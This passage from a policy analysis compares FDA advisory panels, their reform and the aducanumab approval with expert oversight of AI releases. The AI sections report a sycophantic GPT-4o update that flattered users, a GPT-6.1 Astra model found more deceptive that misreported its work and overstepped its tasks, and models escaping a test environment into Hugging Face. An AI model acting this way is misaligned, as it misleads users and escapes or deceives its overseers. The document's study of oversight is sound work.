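A fairer comparison would include every disagreement over a long period and check each drug against the same kind of later trial. Even then, the FDA should be right somewhat more often without having better judgement, because it decides after the panel and often with more information. A single vote also sometimes determines the panel's position. If one member had switched sides on Zusduri, the FDA's decision would have matched the panel's advice.

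These cases show more about the importance of follow-up trials than about whether the FDA or its panels had better judgement. The trials of selinexor and AMX0035 were already under way when the FDA approved the drugs, and both produced results within about 18 months. Patients and doctors then knew whether the early approval had been a mistake. Ten years after eteplirsen's approval, that question is still unanswered, and aducanumab left the market before it could be resolved.

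## How could an agency be made to answer its panel?

Critics of the aducanumab decision have proposed several changes to how the FDA uses its panels. A second meeting would have made the most difference, because the members could have advised on amyloid plaque before the FDA used it as the basis for approval. None of the main proposals would make votes binding, and as of early December 2026 the FDA doesn't appear to have committed to any of them.

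Many of the ideas come from Joseph Daval, Aaron Kesselheim and Ameet Sarpatwari, the Harvard researchers who counted the FDA's approvals after negative votes. They published their proposals in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2022, according to *FDA’s adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* (Schneider, 2022). Kesselheim had resigned over aducanumab the year before. Two of the three reported grants from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that published similar proposals in 2024, so the two sets of proposals aren't fully independent. FasterCures (2024), part of the Milken Institute think tank, sent its suggestions in reply to the FDA's questions about reform.

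### Explaining a departure in public

The Harvard researchers want the FDA to commit to explaining publicly why it rejects a panel's advice. Citeline's *Advisory Committees* reports that other groups also asked for this, and for a summary immediately after each meeting. RAPS reported that Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the duty to explain is stronger after a nearly unanimous vote like the one on aducanumab.

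The proposal would require the FDA to reply to the panel, in addition to producing the reasons and reviews it already has to. A useful reply would say, for each of the members' main objections, whether the FDA disagreed with it, had new evidence about it, or thought it irrelevant to the legal test.

This would have changed less in the aducanumab case than one might expect, because FDA officials did defend the approval in public. But they never explained why they hadn't gone back to the panel. If they had known in April 2021 that they would have to explain this, they might have found it easier to hold another meeting.

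Replying to the panel would take little extra work, since staff already write most of the material. But they might treat the reply as a formality and write it only after the decision was final.

### Asking again when the grounds change

A rule could require the FDA to reconvene a panel whenever the agency changes the legal basis for an approval after a vote. In the closest published proposal, the Harvard researchers asked the FDA to commit to seeking advice on certain kinds of decisions, including accelerated approvals. That commitment would have applied to aducanumab as soon as officials turned to accelerated approval, whatever the panel had said about traditional approval.

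The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a non-profit that assesses whether treatments are worth their price, made a milder request two months after the approval, in *Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021). ICER asked the FDA to be clearer about how it uses its panels and more consistent about when it uses accelerated approval.

At a second meeting on aducanumab, the FDA could have presented the new data on lecanemab and donanemab and asked whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. It could still have approved the drug after another negative vote, but it could no longer have said that the panel had answered a different question.

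The main drawback is delay, which harms patients if the drug works. The FDA could avoid some of this delay by asking a fallback question at the first meeting, as it did with Covid boosters in September 2021. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How and when the FDA seeks outside advice on drug approvals* reports that the FDA's vaccine panel voted 16 to 2 against a third Pfizer-BioNTech dose for everyone aged 16 or over. The FDA then asked about a third dose only for people aged at least 65 or at high risk, and the panel voted 18 to 0 in favour.

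Panel members had suggested the narrower question, but the Harvard researchers thought that adding it at the last minute made the FDA appear to be seeking a yes vote. Publishing the fallback question beforehand would remove much of that suspicion. The FDA could have done this for aducanumab in November 2020, but the panel would have had to answer without the later data on the other two antibodies.

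A fallback question also can't cover everything that happens afterwards. The FDA extended the boosters to all adults in November 2021 and to 16- and 17-year-olds in December without consulting the panel again, citing fast-changing evidence.

There is also a risk that an agency free to call as many meetings as it likes may keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. The panel on AMX0035, the ALS drug, changed its vote after seeing further analyses of the same trial, and the drug then failed. A sensible rule would require a second meeting for new legal grounds or substantial new data, but not for a new analysis of old data. Aducanumab would have met both conditions for a second meeting.

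### Who writes the questions

The staff who review a drug usually also draft the panel's questions. For aducanumab, the questions came from an office whose leaders favoured approval. The Harvard researchers want the FDA to publish its questions in advance and to standardise some of the questions about approval, but they would still let the agency draft them.

Having someone outside the review division, such as the panel's chair or the FDA's statisticians, check the draft voting questions would be a stronger safeguard. In 2020 that person might have objected to the instruction to judge EMERGE "without regard for" ENGAGE. The votes would probably have been much the same, because the panel rejected the evidence despite the wording. A standard list of questions would have helped more if it had included one about each route to approval.

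Standard questions can fail to address the issue in dispute, however. In April 2026 the FDA asked its cancer panel whether switching patients early to AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant gave a clinically meaningful benefit. In the trial, patients switched when a blood test found a mutation, before scans showed their cancer growing. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, told McKenzie that members became fixated on overall survival, which the trial was not large enough to test. A generic question about approval would have given them even less direction.

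Companies also object to how the questions are worded. After the July 2026 vote on deramiocel, the heart treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Capricor's chief executive told BioSpace that the question suggested the FDA had "some type of ulterior motive" against the product. An outside check on the questions would protect the FDA from accusations of bias in either direction, though it would add time before each meeting.

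Arnold Ventures' *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* also proposes training members in the legal standards, because a survey found that they receive no formal training. Training is cheap and would help members notice when a question departs from the law. It would have made little difference in the aducanumab case, because Dunn had told the panel that the FDA wasn't using amyloid as a surrogate.

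### Separate briefing papers

Before aducanumab, the FDA had used joint briefing documents only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement, according to the House committees on Oversight and on Energy and Commerce. Their investigators found that on 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document. Panel members who read that paragraph would have thought Biogen wrote it.

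The committees recommended a protocol for joint documents rather than a ban on them. The FDA's internal review had made a similar recommendation in May 2021, but in August 2022 the agency told the committees that it was still implementing that recommendation. That December, the FDA said it had begun making changes, including examining its use of joint documents, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022).

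A simple rule would let the FDA write a joint briefing document with a company only when the agency's own offices agree about the evidence. That would have ruled one out for aducanumab. Dunn's office would have had to write the agency's paper with the FDA's statisticians instead of with Biogen, and the two groups might have faced their disagreement months earlier, though the vote would hardly have changed.

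Separate papers mean more writing for the FDA and more reading for the panel. They also don't guarantee a balanced account. Before the panel on RP1, the melanoma treatment, the FDA wrote its own paper, which Don Fink, a former FDA biologist, thought went to great lengths to support a position the agency had already settled on. Still, a one-sided paper does less harm when members can compare it with one from the opposing side.

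### When the FDA must call a panel

The Harvard researchers want the FDA to issue guidance on how it decides whether to convene a panel. If the agency won't, they suggest that Congress set minimum requirements. Arnold Ventures wants the FDA to publish a list of the kinds of regulatory questions that would trigger a meeting, and Congress to require standard timing and procedures.

Criteria for holding a first meeting would have made no difference in the aducanumab case, because the FDA did hold one. Meeting criteria would have mattered only if they covered accelerated approvals, no matter how late the FDA chose that route.

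Covering every accelerated approval would require many more meetings. Arnold Ventures counts 59 such approvals from 2002 to 2011 and a total of 278 by 2021. That leaves at most 219 from 2012 to 2021, or about 22 a year, when the FDA's drug panels were down to 18 meetings a year. Many of those approvals relied on familiar measures such as tumour shrinkage, about which a panel would have had little to add. A narrower rule could require a meeting only when the FDA relies on a surrogate it hasn't accepted for that disease before. This rule would have covered aducanumab and eteplirsen with far fewer meetings.

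Fixed criteria would also help companies plan. The FDA told Sydnexis, which makes eye drops for short-sighted children, to prepare for a panel in September 2025. It canceled the meeting in August, after the company had spent millions on preparation, and declined to approve the drug in October. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that at least three companies faced similar reversals.

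Officials' views of panels can change with their jobs, which strengthens the case for criteria. In early 2022 Marty Makary, then an outside critic, called the FDA's approval of Covid boosters for 12- to 15-year-olds without consulting its panel "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News. After he became commissioner in 2025, the number of panel meetings fell steeply.

### Discussion without a vote

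Robert Califf, who led the FDA under President Biden, wanted fewer votes and once suggested that panels might do better to deliberate without voting on products. Panel members can express doubts and conditions in a discussion that they can't in a yes-or-no vote. Without a vote, the agency also has less opportunity to shape the result through the wording of a question, and headline writers have no tally to misread.

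Most panel members disagree with him. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit, interviewed 30 current and former members in 2024, and 87% gave voting the highest score for importance. Its report, *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, also cites a survey of more than 400 members by the consultancy 3D Communications, in which 95% wanted to keep votes on a product's benefits and risks. Members may value their own influence, so these figures are weak evidence that voting improves the FDA's decisions. But Citeline found that industry representatives and a public interest group, which have less of a stake in members' influence, also thought voting important for accountability.

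Dropping the vote in November 2020 would have made it easier for the FDA to avoid answering its panel. The transcript would still have shown a hostile panel, but the agency could more easily have described the discussion as mixed, and critics would have had no ten-to-nothing result to cite. It is better to keep the vote and have members explain it, as they already do.

### Does the FDA need panels on single drugs?

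In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug center, called panels on single drugs redundant and said they took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He preferred to use panels for questions that affect many companies, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works.

Califf had argued for something similar while he was commissioner. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future* reports that he wanted panels to spend more time on topics common to several products, and to have longer for discussion. At a public meeting on amyloid before 2021, for example, the FDA could have learned whether outside experts would accept plaque as a surrogate, and how much of it a drug had to remove. The answers would have helped every company developing such drugs.

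A general panel couldn't have decided how to interpret the EMERGE and ENGAGE trials. Whether a surrogate endpoint is believable often depends on the latest drug's results, so the FDA needs both general meetings and meetings on specific drugs.

Califf himself found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow". He told KFF Health News that FDA staff benefit from hearing what other experts think before making a final decision, and that the public should be able to follow the argument. Fernandez Lynch added that outsiders may ask questions that neither the company nor the agency has thought of. Reshma Ramachandran, a physician and researcher at Yale, pointed out that the FDA often uses panels to help settle internal disagreements, and aducanumab was such a case.

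Tidmarsh soon denied saying that the FDA would abandon panels, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. The health department said the agency would continue to decide case by case.

In March 2026 an anonymous senior FDA official told reporters that advisory panels were costly and slow, and that some members had conflicts of interest or didn't prepare. He also accused drug companies of "curating speakers" for the public hearings, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review*.

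### Who speaks at the hearings

Good evidence supports that last complaint. Leah Rand and colleagues at Harvard studied 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings on new drugs and new uses from 2015 to 2023. Rand says in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* that patients and their relatives made up 48% of the speakers. Among those with experience of the drug, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it.

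It is hard to believe that 99% of the patients in these trials would have said the same. People who dropped out because of side effects, or noticed no benefit, have less reason to travel to Maryland and say so. Companies also pay for many of the trips. Overall, 43% of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and for patients and relatives, the conflict was usually paid travel. Speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11% more likely to recommend approval than those who didn't. Public health advocates were the only group in which a majority, 72%, opposed approval.

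The true share of speakers with conflicts may be higher, because the FDA encourages them to disclose conflicts but doesn't require it. Arnold Ventures cites an earlier study of the committee on anaesthetics and painkillers, in which a quarter of public speakers had conflicts and about a fifth of those had not disclosed them. It wants disclosure to be compulsory.

That would help members judge a speaker's independence, but it wouldn't bring in the missing patients. The FDA could invite a random sample of trial participants, including some who had stopped taking the drug, and pay their fares. This would cost money and raise privacy questions, but it would make the testimony more representative.

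We can't tell from Rand's study whether speeches change votes, because members consider so much else. In the aducanumab case, moving testimony from patients did not persuade the panel. The one-sidedness of the hearings is a better reason to change how the FDA finds speakers than to stop holding meetings.

### Nine months without a drug panel

In July 2025 a panel voted ten to one that Otsuka and Lundbeck hadn't shown that their antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA didn't convene another panel on a drug application until 30 April 2026. Its vaccine advisers met in the meantime to choose strains for seasonal vaccines, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

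The gap was partly deliberate, since some of the agency's leaders disliked panels. But Tidmarsh can't have been the only cause, because the gap lasted almost six months after he resigned in early November 2025. The agency had also lost much of its ability to run meetings. Lawrence reports that in April 2025 the health department fired most of the staff who knew how to organise them. A hiring freeze then kept the FDA from recruiting specialists as temporary members for a cancer panel that May, and an insider told BioSpace that the result was "absolute chaos".

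Makary left in mid-May 2026. His acting replacement, Kyle Diamantas, said publicly that he wanted more panels, and the July meetings on deramiocel and RP1 followed. The FDA still had much to rebuild. The committee that considered both products had only four standing members shortly beforehand, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, so temporary members must have cast most of the votes. The RP1 meeting took place three days before the FDA's decision deadline, which left little time to consider the advice.

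On 1 October the FDA published two notices in the Federal Register inviting nominations for vacant advisory committee seats. *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes rules for choosing members. The notices don't require the FDA to call a panel or to reply to one, and no new law, regulation or guidance appears to have imposed either requirement by early December.

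More members will help only if they are independent. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new panel members, a job that career staff used to do. If political appointees choose people who already agree with them, a second meeting or a better question will not produce useful criticism.

The revival may also depend on who runs the agency. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas, who was leaving the agency. The White House had withdrawn its nominee for permanent commissioner earlier that month, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. Without fixed criteria for when to hold panels, Brenner can hold as many or as few as she likes, but she must explain why if a new kind of drug doesn't go to one.

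## What happens when experts advise against releasing an AI system?

An AI developer can usually release a system even if its experts advise against it. At the end of 2026, most of the people who advised on whether to release an AI system, or a new version of one, worked for the developer or took part at its invitation. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update although some of its testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a new model that had done badly in the company's own tests.

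Biogen needed the FDA's approval before it could sell aducanumab. No American agency has to approve an AI model, so the developer both makes the case for release and decides whether it is good enough. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

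### Advisers inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on models that might cause severe harm, contains the rules for advice inside the company. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the policy: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones.

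The Safety Advisory Group reviews any release that might reach one of these levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group as a team of the company's own safety leaders. The group receives one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

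The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision. Management can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

An FDA panel can't block a decision either, but it votes in public. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major releases, with redactions where it thinks they're necessary. It doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendations, although employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders can't reliably tell how often the chief executive overrules the group, so they couldn't repeat the Harvard researchers' study of FDA panels for OpenAI.

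The group does have one power that the FDA's panels lack: if it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the group decides.

The board of directors has more power. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Management briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The committee can delay a release until the company addresses its concerns (SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*). Under the 2025 policy, the board can also reverse the chief executive's decision.

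Unlike any FDA panel, the committee has a veto. But its members are directors with duties to the company, and they depend heavily on management for information. In 2024 they included a retired general, a former Sony executive and the head of the website Quora, so most weren't specialists in AI safety.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI hadn't strictly broken a promise, because it had only said what it expected to do, but the advisers were applying rules that the company itself considered out of date. Both the group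 and the board committee still had a role in November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea.

Anthropic went furthest with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, and METR may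 say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

These are good terms for publication, and in one respect they are better than an FDA panel's. The aducanumab panel had to rely on a joint briefing document, while METR's staff can look for themselves and question employees. But the published terms give METR no power to delay a release. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks. That makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, and METR is there only because Anthropic let it in.

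Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR was the only one in the top tier in October. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An FDA adviser with a comparable stake in a drugmaker would normally need a waiver to take part.

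OpenAI was slower, and in October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence is inconclusive. Either way, evaluators depend on employees who feel free to talk, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to.

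On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

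Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower question than whether to release a model. An auditor could find every control working properly and still think the model too dangerous for the public. The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a standard method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The board committee must ensure the company fixes any problems, which might mean delaying a release, though the text doesn't mention delays.

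The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing expert advice to lead to legal action. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate, and under Article 93 it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the FDA's panels, the scientific panel can raise concerns without being asked. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

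As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would have set up a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would have let certifiers or auditors block a release.

| Body | Who chooses it | Is its advice public? | Can it stop or delay a release? |
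|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it | No |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | The board, from its own directors | OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes, with limited redactions | No |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | The company | It reports to the board committee | No |
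| Board committee under the accord | The company | The accord doesn't require it | Not stated |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The AI Act doesn't require it for alerts | No, but the Commission can act on its alert |

### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt "off"

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains what happened and is the main source for the decision to release the update.

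After a model's initial training, OpenAI refines it by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

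Before release, automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

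None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either, so OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease among people who knew the model well. It released the update because users liked it.

By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behaviour. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problems. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B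 tests looked good.

OpenAI relied on users' approval as a stand-in for whether the model was good for them, much as the FDA relied on aducanumab's reduction of plaque as a stand-in for whether the drug helped patients. Both measures had clearly improved, but the experts doubted that this was enough. OpenAI's measure had a further weakness because the company had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then tested it partly by asking whether users liked it. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that test whether or not it helped them.

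The testers' advice was much weaker than the aducanumab panel's, though. The testers were employees and took no vote, and OpenAI doesn't report that any of them recommended against release. The panel gave specific reasons for its vote. OpenAI is therefore easier to excuse for overriding its testers than the FDA is for not consulting its panel again.

That the testers were right in this case also doesn't show how much weight such unease deserves. That depends on how often testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out fine, and OpenAI gives no figures. If they have doubts about most updates, acting on every doubt would stop most updates.

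OpenAI learned that it was wrong in about three days, whereas aducanumab's confirmatory trial never produced a result. A company can easily withdraw software that runs on its own servers, and users soon notice visible faults across hundreds of millions of conversations. Being able to reverse a release quickly makes it more reasonable to release first and correct later, provided that the harm shows up early and a rollback can undo it. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would not show up early and a rollback would not undo it.

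The *Preparedness Framework* would probably not have caught the problem. Sycophancy isn't among its tracked capabilities, and OpenAI had just removed AI persuasion from the risks the policy covers, to handle it by other means. OpenAI's account of the update doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group.

### Axon's armed drones

The clearest case of a company overriding its ethics advisers is an older one, at Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and body cameras for the police. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Axon had followed some of the board's earlier advice, including not to put facial recognition in its body cameras.

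Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot (The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). Axon proposed a narrow pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a later report by the members who resigned.

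On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings and station them in schools and other likely targets. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Its members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

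Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, believed that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He compared them to sprinklers that limit a fire before firefighters arrive. His argument supports discussing the idea, but Axon had announced a plan to develop the drones and could have asked the board first.

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence the company. Most accounts, including the members' own, give the board's size as 12, but Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives it as 13. Twelve is more likely because it matches the number of votes in May.

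Axon paused the project at once, but the former members later reported that the company was still pursuing armed drones. The Markup reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones by September 2023.

Axon's conduct resembles the FDA's more closely than OpenAI's does. Axon and the FDA each asked their advisers one question, received a no vote, and then went ahead on a different question that they hadn't put to them. Axon moved from a small police pilot, which its advisers had voted against, to schools across the country.

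But Axon's change was harder to defend than the FDA's. A member of the FDA's panel could consistently have voted no on the EMERGE trial and yes on plaque reduction, whereas a board that opposed a limited trial with trained police officers was very unlikely to support putting the same weapon in schools. Axon also had less excuse than the FDA for not asking its advisers about the change, because it had committed to consulting the board, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

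The Axon resignations also had a faster effect than those of the three FDA advisers. Nine people, three-quarters of the board, resigned together over a product that didn't exist yet. Axon lost little by stopping work on it, and no patients were waiting for it. Withdrawing an approved drug would have meant a long legal process.

### A unanimous council and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

The closest recent parallel to the aducanumab panel is a council whose members OpenAI chose. In October 2025, the company announced the council, a group of researchers and clinicians whose role was to "advise us, pose questions" and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025).

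In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on "adult mode", a planned setting that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text for adults. All eight members opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that people could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

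OpenAI kept working on the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The council's second concern soon looked justified, because at one point the company's age-detection system classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have let through around 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users. By March OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely, but it insisted that adult mode was still coming.

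OpenAI had a failing age check and other unsolved safety problems, which were reason enough to delay adult mode, so the council shouldn't be credited with the delay. The council's other objection, about dependency, applies to adults too, so even a perfect age check wouldn't resolve it. If OpenAI launches adult mode once the age check works, it will have addressed only one of its advisers' objections.

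Like the FDA's panel, the council was made up of outside experts, gave its advice before the decision and was unanimous. But it met in private, and the public knows its advice only because someone told a newspaper. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote in one place and members who "unanimously pushed back" in another, so even the form of the advice is unclear. OpenAI could have launched the feature without the public knowing that its advisers objected, which the FDA could not have done with aducanumab.

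### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers.

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The newspaper didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.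 Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

This decision is good evidence that adverse findings can stop a release at a leading AI company, even when stopping it hurts the company. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show a new product. It explained its reasons publicly but did not publish the test results that would let outsiders check them.

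Circumstances made it easier than usual to say no to the release. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Officials and researchers were calling for stronger oversight, and Altman had just endorsed slower development. A model that exceeded its authority after release would have been especially damaging that autumn. OpenAI also had other new models to sell, having added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

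Astra also didn't test OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to block a release on its testers' judgement even when the measurements look good, because this time the measurements were bad. Experts are much easier to follow when they can point to a failed test than when they only have a feeling that something is wrong.

The public accounts don't show who made the decision. Jain explained it, but none of the reports attributes it to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The group may have recommended against release and persuaded the chief executive, or management may have decided before the group had to make a recommendation. A vote like an FDA panel's would at least have shown what the advisers thought.

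## How much weight should an expert panel have in AI deployment decisions?

If a developer can't withdraw an AI system after release, a panel's vote against releasing it should suspend the release until a second review. If the developer can withdraw the system quickly, publishing a reply to the panel is usually enough. A binding veto would require an agreed standard for what counts as safe, which doesn't exist yet.

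A panel's vote could carry any of four degrees of weight:

- Advice only: the decision-maker listens to the panel and then does as it likes.
- Advice with a published reply: the decision-maker must answer the panel's main objections in public before going ahead.
- Suspension: a negative vote stops the release until a second review, after which the decision-maker may still go ahead.
- Veto: nothing goes out unless the panel agrees.

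### The four degrees applied to aducanumab

The FDA's panel gave advice only. The agency had to record its reasons for approving the drug, but it owed the panel no answer.

If the FDA had been required to publish a reply to the panel before making its decision, officials would have had to explain why they trusted plaque reduction as a guide to clinical benefit when ENGAGE's high-dose patients lost plaque but declined as fast as those on placebo. The FDA would probably have approved the drug anyway, but officials would have had a chance to reconsider as they wrote the explanation.

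Suspension would have made more difference, because it would have forced the FDA to hold a second panel meeting, which it never did. Once senior officials backed accelerated approval in April 2021, they would have had to put the question about plaque to the panel before acting. The FDA could still have approved the drug if the panel had voted no again, but with some delay.

The effect of a panel veto would depend on what it covered. The FDA could still have switched to accelerated approval, as it did, if the veto had covered only the November question about EMERGE. A veto over the drug itself would have let the panel block aducanumab without considering the argument about plaque. Veto power would also give an agency more reason to avoid its panels, and the FDA was already consulting its own much less often by 2021.

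### An invented AI release

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that writes and runs software. Its policy allows a release if tests show that the agent's safeguards stop people from using it for cyberattacks. The policy also allows a "provisional" release if some measure is reasonably likely to predict safe use and the company monitors customers afterwards.

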